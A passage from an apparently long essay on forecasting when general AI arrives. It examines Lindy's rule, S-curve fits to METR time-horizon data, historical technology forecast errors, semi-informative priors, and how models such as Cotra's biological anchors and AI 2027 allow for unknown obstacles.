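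A field in this state has trouble recognising a barrier because its members disagree about what would count as an anomaly. One forecaster might see a flat year on a benchmark as a stall, while another might think the benchmark no longer measures progress. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing on triggers in advance as a partial remedy. For example, people who expect general AI to be far off should revise their assumptions if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. Forecasters with short timelines could likewise name results that would count against their forecasts. Lakatos's test would then apply to the forecasts as well, since a forecaster who changes a model after each surprise but never predicts the next one is running what he called a degenerating programme.

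### Would a new paradigm take long?

Even a correct diagnosis that the current path is degenerating might not delay general AI by much. Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, written in 2026. He considers sceptics who think that large language models can never become general AI and that a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the network design of 2017 behind today's models, must come first. Nine years have passed since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. With no other knowledge, Lindy's rule suggests that the next breakthrough of each size will take about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that it arrives within x years, when t years have passed since the last one, is

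x / (t + x)

For the transformer, t is 9, so the chance reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine. For deep learning, it reaches 25% after just over five years. Alexander concludes that even these sceptics should take seriously the possibility of general AI by the early 2030s.

The answer depends on how large the missing change is. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, the first network with several layers, from 1967. If general AI needs a change as deep as that one, t is 59 and the 25% point is about twenty years away. He thinks this is unlikely, because the brain is a neural network. The rule gives the chance of some breakthrough, which might not be the one that general AI needs. If only half of such breakthroughs are suitable, the chance of a suitable one within three years falls from 25% to about 12%.

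His second argument is that laboratories already have many proposals they have not tried at scale. As long as language models keep improving with scale, nobody has a strong reason to risk money on the alternatives. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while developers tested these ideas, and then progress would resume from the same point. He thinks developers spent most of the years between the transformer and ChatGPT building larger systems, which the laboratories now have.

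The history of neural networks supports this in part. In 2015 researchers in a well-funded field overcame a new obstacle within months, and in 2024 developers moved to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before most outsiders noticed that the older approach was slowing. But speech researchers took years to adopt a method that some of them already had. Today's abundant money and chips help only if one of the proposals waiting to be tried is suitable.

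Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised continual learning as one candidate for a deeper change. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so it doesn't go on learning from its work as a person does. One reader, relying on an argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes, said that developers cannot turn a system trained by imitation into a continual learner and must train for continual learning from the start. Another answered that companies have little reason to build a continual learner while they replace their models every few months. If the first reader is right, Alexander's few months of confusion could become years, but if the second is right, companies could develop the ability quickly once they had a reason to.

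Alexander also expects a new approach to start where language models stop and improve at about the same rate. *Foom and Doom 1* gives a reason to doubt this. It describes a hypothetical AI that learns more as a brain does, and argues that most of the work would go into making it useful at all. For years it would look unsuccessful compared with language models, and then it might overtake them quickly. A critic replied that developers could combine it with training on human text, which would make its progress more gradual. Without that training, a forecaster who followed only the time horizons of language models would have almost no warning.

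## Estimating the chance that a trend stops for an unknown reason

A forecaster who cannot name the next barrier can still ask how long a trend like this one is likely to last. Sceptics often answer that every exponential eventually bends into an S-curve, or sigmoid. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander agreed, but replied that this doesn't show when the bend will come. An epidemic grows exponentially until few people are left to infect. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. But analysts often expect the bend too early. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off in countries where they kept falling. The International Energy Agency made a similar mistake about solar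 power, forecasting year after year that growth would tail off when it continued.

The best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when it will peak. AI forecasters understand some of what drives AI, such as the cost of data centres, but nobody can fully explain why larger networks do better, so nobody knows when that might stop. Alexander recommends Lindy's rule for forecasters who know only how long a process has lasted, and he also applies it to the wait for a new paradigm. The rule predicts that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, so a show that has run for two weeks should run for two more.

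### Lindy's rule

Suppose a trend will last T years in all, and somebody looks at it when it is t years old. If there is nothing special about that moment, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next x years if T is less than t + x, which means that the fraction is greater than t/(t + x). The chance of that is

1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x)

The rule gives an 86% chance that a geyser will erupt within the hour if it last erupted ten minutes ago, and a chance of about one in 900 million if it last erupted 100,000 years ago.

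Alexander dates the current trend in AI to 2019, so t is 7, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. Over four years the chance is 36%, and over ten years 59%. These figures depend heavily on the start date, which could also be 2012, when a deep network won the ImageNet contest, or 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 10 years |
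|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 12.5% | 22% | 42% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 36% | 59% |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 83% |

A forecaster who finds the three dates equally plausible can average the probabilities they give, which yields a 28% chance that the trend stops within two years. The usual summary of the rule, that a process will last about as long again as it already has, describes the median. The mean is infinite because the rule gives so much probability to very long lifetimes.

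The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the argument in 1993, but he first used it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If he was seeing the Wall at a random point in its life, there was a 50% chance that he was in the middle half. In that case, it would stand for another third to three times its present age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. For 95% confidence, Gott's range for the remaining life runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For a trend that began in 2019, that is about two months to 273 years.

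The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott's rule ignores whatever people know about the thing they are predicting. His 2008 sequel, which has the same main title, argued that the usual derivations are flawed and that nothing justifies using the rule indiscriminately. Before observers know the age, they may be equally likely to have arrived at any point in the lifetime. Once they know it, they have to consider how common lifetimes of each length are, which can change the answer completely. For example, the rule gives a ten-year-old dog a 50% chance of reaching twenty, which is far too high. The rule follows only if the observer starts out thinking that a lifetime between 1 and 10 years is as likely as one between 10 and 100, or between 10,000 and 100,000. That may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the subject, but few AI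 forecasters know so little.

### What the rule leaves out

Under Lindy's rule, the yearly risk that a trend ends falls as the trend gets older, but a trend that depends on growing inputs may become more fragile with age. Spending on computing hardware has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, if the largest training run cost $1 billion today, the largest run would cost about $98 billion in five years and $1.5 trillion in eight. Developers would eventually run short of money, chips or electricity, however old the trend was. Such a shortage would end the trend, but it would not count as a barrier.

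The rule counts every kind of ending. It gives the chance that a trend changes shape, and the change could be a speed-up. The growth of the time horizon has already sped up in this way. Williams cites METR's finding that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI itself is helping with the research. So Lindy's 22% is much too high for the chance of an unforeseen barrier. Suppose that half of all changes are slowdowns, that half of the slowdowns come from the method rather than from money, politics or a worn-out test, and that in 40% of those cases nobody had described the cause. Then the chance of an unforeseen barrier within two years is

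0.22 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 2%

and the ten-year chance is about 6%. The fractions are invented, but any sensible choice would reduce the figure considerably.

People also do not notice trends at random moments. METR published its chart in March 2025, after six years of growth had made the trend striking. If people only noticed trends in the second half of a trend's life, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years would double to 44%. If they only noticed trends in the first half, the chance would be zero, because the trend would have at least seven years left. A trend that attracts more observers each year will have most of its observers near its end, as a fashion does. However, people with money at stake look for promising trends early.

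The measured trend may also not be the one that matters. Naam converted benchmark scores into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work. Lindy's rule, applied to the benchmark's long record, gives no estimate for the internal measure, which OpenAI has tracked only since the middle of 2026.

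A forecaster could describe the same progress as steady or explosive, depending on the unit. Fithian showed that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI, but doesn't dispute that the measured horizon has grown exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks without converting the result into human time, has instead risen roughly in a straight line.

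Some critics object to extrapolating any trend without a causal account of it. Somebody who knows only that a candle has burned for four hours might expect four more, but anyone who can see that only a stub is left will make a better forecast. Spain's economy had grown strongly for more than a decade by 2007, but someone who extended that trend for ten years would have been badly wrong. A forecaster who knows what causes a trend can check whether the cause still holds, such as whether the supply of chips is still growing.

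But causal accounts also have a poor record, because they leave out causes that nobody has thought of. The solar forecasters had plenty of reasons to expect a slowdown. People can usually list what is driving a trend now more easily than they can imagine what will drive it next, so they tend to see too many limits. A forecaster with a causal model should use it for the period and inputs it covers, and give some weight to simple extrapolation beyond them.

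### Fitting an S-curve

It would be much better to read the ceiling from the data. As the earlier comparison of the two curves showed, data from well before the midpoint of a logistic cannot fix its ceiling. The size of the difference is easy to work out. Let h be the height of the logistic curve, E the height of the exponential that it resembles at the start, and L the ceiling. Then

1 − h/E = h/L

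so the logistic falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling that it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% lower, which nobody would notice in METR's data. ErnestScribbler found that merely taking account of people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the estimated horizons by 28–47%. Someone who could detect only a 25% shortfall would see nothing until the horizon had reached a quarter of its ceiling. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an unslowed trend would cover the remaining distance in about seven months.

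Forecasters who fit a logistic curve anyway get very unstable estimates of its ceiling. Suppose they measure a horizon three times at equal intervals and find 1 hour, 2 hours and h₃ hours, where h₃ is close to 4. A logistic has three unknown parameters, so these measurements determine it exactly, and its ceiling is 4/(4 − h₃) hours.

| Third measurement (hours) | Implied ceiling (hours) |
|---|---|
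| 3.5 | 8 |
| 3.8 | 20 |
| 3.9 | 40 |
| 3.98 | 200 |
| 4.0 | none |

A 2.5% difference in one measurement separates a ceiling of one working week from no ceiling. METR therefore warns that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or levels at which the curve flattens.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the last of them from November 2025. The fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow and the curve is halfway to its ceiling, at 6 June 2025. The best models released on either side of that date had horizons of about 1.5 and 2.3 hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of three to five hours.

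Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the raw horizons, while METR had fitted the logarithms. With raw horizons, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts sixteen times as much as a 100% error on a 4-minute one, so the last few models largely determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested every curve on the same data they fitted it to.

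Their second model is more interesting because it proposes a cause. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from training in reasoning, each following its own S-curve. In the fitted version, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. They also proved that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing steeply until the last inflection point and then flattens. A smooth trend could therefore be made up of a series of separate technologies, as the airspeed record was. If no new technology followed, the trend would end. They left others to judge whether a new one would arrive.

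The simple S-curve failed almost at once. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint appeared, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end is above the ceiling the fit implied. In December 2025, METR had published a horizon of about five hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, but that model was not among the 15 in the Wharton data.

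The second model did little better. It gave nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then forecast a plateau, but by November the horizon was doubling faster than before. The model's defenders could answer, perhaps correctly, that another breakthrough must have arrived. But the model cannot help anyone forecast if its defenders identify each breakthrough only after the trend has continued. *Position*, a later version of the paper that appeared at a machine-learning conference, still put the inflection point of the simple curve in the past.

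Forecasts that extended the trend were also too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, in case growth had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. By November the best models could finish tasks of about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. METR's tasks had changed by then, so the comparison is approximate, but an S-curve, a plain extrapolation and an extrapolation adjusted upwards were all too low.

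The Wharton group wrote that it was trying to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Its modest claim that such forecasts are fragile still holds, because no early data can rule out a ceiling just above the latest model, but the date it gave for the inflection point has not held up.

### Forecast errors in other technologies

Researchers can measure how wrong extrapolation has been by collecting many past trends. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the cost histories of 53 technologies. They modeled each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that its logarithm falls each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. They then used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates with only the data available at each date and comparing them with what happened.

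If K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of years used to estimate the trend, the variance of the forecast error after τ years is roughly

K²(τ + τ²/m)

In Farmer and Lafond's model, forecast errors come from shocks that accumulate after the forecast and from small errors in estimating the trend, which matter more the further ahead one looks. Their full version also allows for shocks that persist from one year to the next. They found that, after rescaling, the errors for different technologies and horizons followed the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate how uncertain an extrapolation is without knowing what will go wrong.

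A rough application to AI uses seven years of data. Suppose the yearly shock is one doubling of the time horizon. This figure is invented, although annual growth has varied between about two and three doublings. The typical error is then about one doubling after one year, two after three years and five after ten. Five doublings is a factor of 32, and a horizon 32 times longer than the trend predicts is as likely as one 32 times shorter.

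The random walk gives a much lower chance of a stall than Lindy's rule. If the trend is two doublings a year, the chance that the horizon will be no longer in three years than it is now is less than 2%, because the shocks would have to cancel six expected doublings. Lindy's rule gives a 30% chance that a seven-year-old trend will end within three years. The random walk allows for random shocks around a fixed trend, but not for a permanent change in the trend itself. Lindy's rule allows for that change but doesn't predict what happens afterwards. The chance of a stall within three years is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

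*Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a similar comparison from 2013, in which Nagy and colleagues tested several rules for forecasting the cost of technologies. The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good. They found that the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew linearly with the forecasting horizon, typically by 2.5% a year. They concluded that technological progress is forecastable.

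Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from cumulative production, on the theory that companies learn by producing, while Moore's law uses only the date. Yet *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. The same is true when AI forecasters extrapolate the time horizon by date and then by computing power, and get matching answers. The time horizon and computing power have grown smoothly together, so both methods would probably miss a barrier.

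These studies are a fairer sample than a list of famous stalls, but still somewhat biased. The 53 technologies all had clear records of falling cost, so the sample excludes technologies that never improved and probably many that people abandoned. Falling cost also differs from rising capability, because a solar panel that costs half as much does the same job, whereas an AI with twice the time horizon has to do something harder.

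### Default scepticism

Williams starts from the outcome instead of the trend. The people he doubts expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, quickly become far more capable than any person, and transform the world soon after. That would be the largest and fastest transformation in history. Williams argues that crazy things rarely happen, so such claims should start with a low probability and need very strong evidence.

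The principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence doesn't set a starting probability. Suppose we start at 1%, and the evidence is 50 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability rises to 34%, which is too high to ignore. It also matters which claim the sceptic calls extraordinary. Four more doublings of the time horizon would take about 14 months at the present rate and bring it to tasks of 16 working weeks. Lindy's rule gives only about a 15% chance that the trend will end first, so that prediction isn't extraordinary. The extraordinary claim is that AI able to do long software tasks will go on to transform the world. Scepticism about that outcome is therefore much better supported than scepticism about the next year of the trend.

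Williams knows of no decisive argument for scepticism, so sceptics must accept that their opponents may be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also grants that those opponents seem to have a better forecasting record than many of their critics. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that people overestimate the speed and scale of change, not that they have its direction wrong. He rejects confident predictions that deep learning is about to stall. A sudden stall would be a surprise because the trend has been so smooth, and an unforeseen advance that brought general AI years early would be a surprise too. Default scepticism gives forecasters reason to start with low probabilities for both.

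### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written before the recent rapid progress, Davidson (2021) worked out how to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He defined this as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. A prior is a probability assigned before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's is semi-informative because it uses a few facts, such as when the field began and how often researchers achieve very ambitious goals, but ignores how close general AI now seems.

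Epoch AI describes the basic model. Each calendar year is a trial with the same chance of success, p, but nobody knows what p is. Every year that passes without success makes low values of p more likely. If n trials have failed, the chance of success within the next m trials is

m / (b + n + m)

where b is a number that represents the forecaster's initial pessimism. The chance of success on the very first trial is 1/(b + 1). Setting b to 1 gives Laplace's rule of succession, which would have meant a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. Davidson thought that absurd and preferred about 1 in 300, so b is 299. He dated the field from 1956, so 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020. The chance of success by 2036 was then 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%. With b set to 1 it would have been 20%.

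Lindy's formula has the same form, with the age t in place of b + n. In both methods, the rate of an event is unknown, and the forecaster estimates it from the years in which nothing happened. Davidson's method also lets the forecaster start out pessimistic or optimistic, which Lindy's rule does not.

Davidson also counted trials in researcher-years and in computation. Because more people work on AI each year and use more computing power, these versions put many more trials in the near future than in the past. After combining the versions, Davidson estimated about an 8% chance of general AI by 2036, with other reasonable choices giving 1% to 18%. For 2100, the companion *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives a central estimate of 20% and a range of 5% to 35%. The 2036 figures now look much too low because Davidson deliberately left out the evidence that has moved forecasts most.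 The model also treats each year as an independent trial, although researchers build on the previous year's results.

For barriers, the event is the end of the trend, and the estimate again depends on what counts as a trial. The time horizon has doubled about 16 times since 2019, when the best model managed tasks of about two seconds. Going from a working week to a forty-year career would take about 11 more doublings. If each doubling is a trial and b is zero, the chance that the trend ends on the way is 11/27, or 41%. If each calendar year is a trial, those 11 doublings take about 3.3 years at the present rate, and the chance is 32%. A forecaster who started with a 1 in 20 risk per doubling would set b to 19 and get 24%. These figures again include endings of every kind, so unforeseen barriers account for only a small part of each.

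Forecasters can estimate a rate for unforeseen advances too. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks has four entries since 2010, or one every four years, and at that rate there is about a 53% chance of at least one more within three years. But advances of this size helped to produce the trend, so extending the trend already assumes that they will keep coming, and adding them separately would count them twice. Only an advance that is bigger or comes sooner than usual should bring the forecast forward. If the usual ones stop coming, the trend is likely to slow.

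## How published timeline models allow for unknown obstacles

Lindy's rule ignores what drives a trend when estimating the chance that it will end. The best-known timeline forecasts instead come from detailed models of AI progress, which include only the factors their builders thought of. Some builders reserve part of the probability for everything else. More often, they run the model and then adjust its result using their own judgement, which is called an out-of-model adjustment.

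### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy explicitly sets aside some probability for possibilities its model doesn't cover. The report forecasts when we will have transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when someone could afford that much.

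Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, so Cotra spread her probability over six hypotheses. She gave 5% to the lowest estimate, the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ in all. She gave 10% to the highest estimate, all the computation performed by nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. Another 10% went to a hypothesis based on the size of the human genome, and 65% to three versions of scaling up neural networks. She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of the six was right.

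The calculation assigned no arrival date to the 10% reserved for unknown obstacles, so the forecast probability could not exceed 90% for any year. The reserve moved the median only two or three years later, to about 2050, because the probability was rising by roughly two percentage points a year near that date.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, largely because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a similar change in a model that Davidson built on the same approach. Its median was originally 2040, but newer data on computing power and algorithms move it to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Both forecasts moved earlier because of factors the modellers had already listed, while the reserve for unknown obstacles allowed only for a later date.

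### The listed gaps in AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, explicitly allows for unknown obstacles. Lifland and Jurkovic worked with professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 copies of this AI system for every research engineer it employs, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

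The forecasters trusted the benchmarks-and-gaps method most. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks from METR. They estimated when AI would match the best human scores on it, then listed what would still separate that AI from a superhuman coder. The table gives their median estimate for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
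|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps ("unknown unknowns") | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The last row makes up about 13% of the total for Lifland, 9% for Jurkovic and 20% for FutureSearch. Lifland gave an 80% chance that the unknown gaps would take between 1 and 30 months. The model uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, so these two figures determine the chance of any longer delay. The spread of the bell curve is

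σ = ln(30/1) / (2 × 1.28) ≈ 1.33

and a delay of ten years lies

ln(120/5.5) / 1.33 ≈ 2.3

spreads above the median, which gives it a probability of about 1%. The row therefore allows for unforeseen difficulties that take months or a couple of years, and hardly at all for a barrier.

Lifland's complete forecast still had a long tail, with an 80% interval from 2025 to after 2050. The gaps in the simulation are strongly correlated, so when one is unusually large, the others tend to be too. The simulation also halves the growth of computing power from 2029. Most of the long delays therefore come from listed gaps that turn out much bigger than expected.

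In *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027* (2025), Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained why his team's figures were larger than the other forecasters'. Their biggest disagreement was over working without feedback, which added 14 months, while unknown gaps added 10. The team's leading candidate for an unforeseen difficulty was communication among AI agents, which have to divide up a project and then fit the parts together. Because the team could name this difficulty, some of the months in the "unknown" row cover obstacles that forecasters can foresee.

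Their simpler method extended METR's time horizon and had no such row. Lifland allowed for omissions by raising the horizon a superhuman coder would need. He thought it would need to complete real projects that take people six months, but he required a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks because those tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback. His 80% interval for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. Raising the requirement from six working months to ten working years adds about 4.3 doublings, or 19 months at the forecast's rate of 4.5 months per doubling.

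Lifland assigned a 45% probability to the horizon doubling at a steady pace, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. From a starting horizon of 15 minutes, these cases take about 6, 3 and 14 years to reach the target of ten years, without allowing for AI speeding up research. The horizon keeps growing in all three cases, and even the slowest reaches the target by about 2039.

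### What the April 2025 adjustment covered

After running the models, the forecasters published "all-things-considered" medians. Lifland's was 2030, compared with 2028 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Jurkovic's moved from 2027 to 2028 and FutureSearch's from 2032 to 2033. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that the adjustment accounted for influences "such as geopolitics and macroeconomics", but gave no breakdown.

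Schwarz explained that FutureSearch added a year to its forecast because governments might intervene or China might invade Taiwan. A leading laboratory might also stumble, for instance by losing a lawsuit, or might not make superhuman coders its first priority. None of these is a technical obstacle, so the extra year does not account for barriers on the current path.

Lifland had a different reason. In the AI Futures Project's later account, he recalled that his instinct in April 2025 had been to lengthen the forecast because of unknown unknowns. The two adjustments therefore covered different risks, but readers could not have told them apart from the published table at the time.

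Jurkovic's adjustment is also odd because it moved his median a year later but brought the late end of his 80% interval forward, from 2044 to 2040. Someone making room for a long unforeseen barrier would normally move the late end further out.

### New gaps and mistakes in the model

Soon after the forecast came out, a critic objected that listing gaps is an unreliable way to forecast AI, because people find more gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. One of the forecasters replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from what general AI requires. But he accepted that chess was a warning, since people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master it.

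The effect of this objection on the dates depends on how fast the newly found gaps shrink. Lifland's six listed gaps add up to 37 months. Suppose that crossing them reveals new gaps half as large in total, crossing those reveals more that are half as large again, and so on. The whole series comes to

37 / (1 − 0.5) = 74 months

His own allowance of 5.5 months corresponds to a ratio of about 0.13 instead of 0.5. If each round of new gaps were as large as the last, AI would never become a superhuman coder.

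The method could also overestimate the time remaining. It adds up the time needed to close each gap because each milestone includes everything in the one before. In practice, developers work on all the gaps at once, and one new technique can close several. For example, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improved mathematics, programming and the handling of long tasks at the same time.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecast. He drew six curves that could each be said to fit METR's data if a forecaster found plausible reasons to ignore some points. Some curves reached superhuman coding within about a year, others took up to ten years, and one never reached it because it levelled off at a horizon of 10 hours. AI models have since passed 10 hours, but he chose that ceiling only as an illustration and could have chosen a higher one.

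*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) agreed with titotal that many lines fit the data. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on models with so little support, but Lifland answered that everyone has to rely on some forecast. For example, someone deciding whether to go to law school has to weigh a large cost now against earnings over a whole career, and ignoring AI in that decision amounts to assuming that general AI is far away.

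titotal also found a mistake by running the model backwards. According to the model, AI in earlier years had made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The cause was the way the model filled in AI's effect on the speed of research between two estimates, 1.1 times in early 2025 and 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. Halfway between them the program used

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

when Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the speed-up above 1, which gives

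1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Fixing this moved the median nine months later. Together, the corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the forecasters themselves moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland's adjusted median of 2030 was thus much closer to the corrected model than the original model was. That is a point in favour of adjusting for unknown unknowns, but the unknown here was an error in the forecasters' own program. Critics can find such errors by checking the code, and each one they find makes further errors less likely, but these checks cannot reveal a barrier in the technology.

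### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group replaced its forecast with the AI Futures Model. The model combines computing power, human researchers and help from AI into "effective compute", and predicts when this will be enough for an Automated Coder, an AI that can take over a company's programming. It then predicts how quickly AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

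The new model forecast that a superhuman coder would arrive about three to five years later than the old model had. Roughly two years of the five-year delay came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation. New parameter estimates, slower growth in inputs, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year. The forecasters could have described all of these factors in April 2025, but the old model left out or mishandled some of them.

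Shortages of chips, money or staff can delay a milestone in the AI Futures Project's new model. But each simulation sets some amount of effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives, so the model contains no barrier that more of the same inputs can't eventually overcome. Kokotajlo raised the possibility of adding a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend, but left the question open. The AI Futures Project also noted that nobody should confidently extend a trend of this age for thirty years, although some of its simulations run past 2050.

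The forecasters adjusted for these omissions in different ways after running the model. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His two main reasons were that the model might contain mistakes and limitations, and that it did not represent a shortage of data. He made a smaller allowance for mistakes than before because the new model was better tested. Better testing is a good reason to expect fewer bugs, but it is not evidence about whether the current path will run into a barrier.

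Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no general AI in 2050. He was skeptical of most claimed limits because developers had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. The two that seemed plausible to him were the lack of continual learning and the large amount of data that AI needs to learn something. He doubted that either would stop AI from speeding up research, and he expected new paradigms to follow quickly once it did.

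In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The August update added two ways of estimating the date that did not depend on the time horizon. One extends the growth of AI companies' revenue, and the other extends uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift calculation is

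months left = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the uplift now, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder would exist, and D is the time in which u − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and 5 months. That gives about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to spring 2028. Like the time-horizon method, the formula extends a trend until it reaches a target and has no term for a stall on the way.

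Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement reduces the risk that he misjudged what one measure means, but all three would miss the same unforeseen barrier.

The August update also made the forecasts explicitly conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the forecasters differed on whether their forecasts allowed for government action, and some had assumed the opposite of what the documentation implied. Since August their forecasts have excluded political delays, which were one of FutureSearch's reasons for its 2025 adjustment. An out-of-model adjustment would now mainly cover technical obstacles.

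Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, found the model too confident when it gave 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these figures to 60% and 80%, partly because of unknown unknowns. If he had done this only by supposing a barrier that lasts beyond 2035, its probability would be

1 − 60/70 ≈ 14% or 1 − 80/90 ≈ 11%

depending on which date he used. He did not describe the adjustment this way, but the two results are close enough that his judgement resembles a barrier with a chance of a little over one in ten.

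Halstead also allowed for unknown obstacles after the Automated Coder. In a quarter of his simulations, he required progress from there to AI that matches the best human experts at almost everything to take at least six months, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model lacks. The group had already found one such bottleneck, because until shortly before the update the model left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with each new method. The six-month minimum prevents a very sudden jump in those simulations, but it is much too short to represent a barrier.

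Lifland and Halstead both treated unknown unknowns as a reason for later dates. One argument for this is that a forecast of rapid progress depends on many things going as expected. But the trend already reflects the ordinary difficulties that developers overcame, so the allowance should cover only unusually bad ones. Unknown factors can also bring the date forward. If the group's November 2026 forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is right, Lifland's December 2025 adjustment moved his median in the wrong direction.

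### Ten steps multiplied together

Some forecasters list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. The contest's demanding definition of AGI required AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, for no more than a person would cost. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the other steps had succeeded.

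| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
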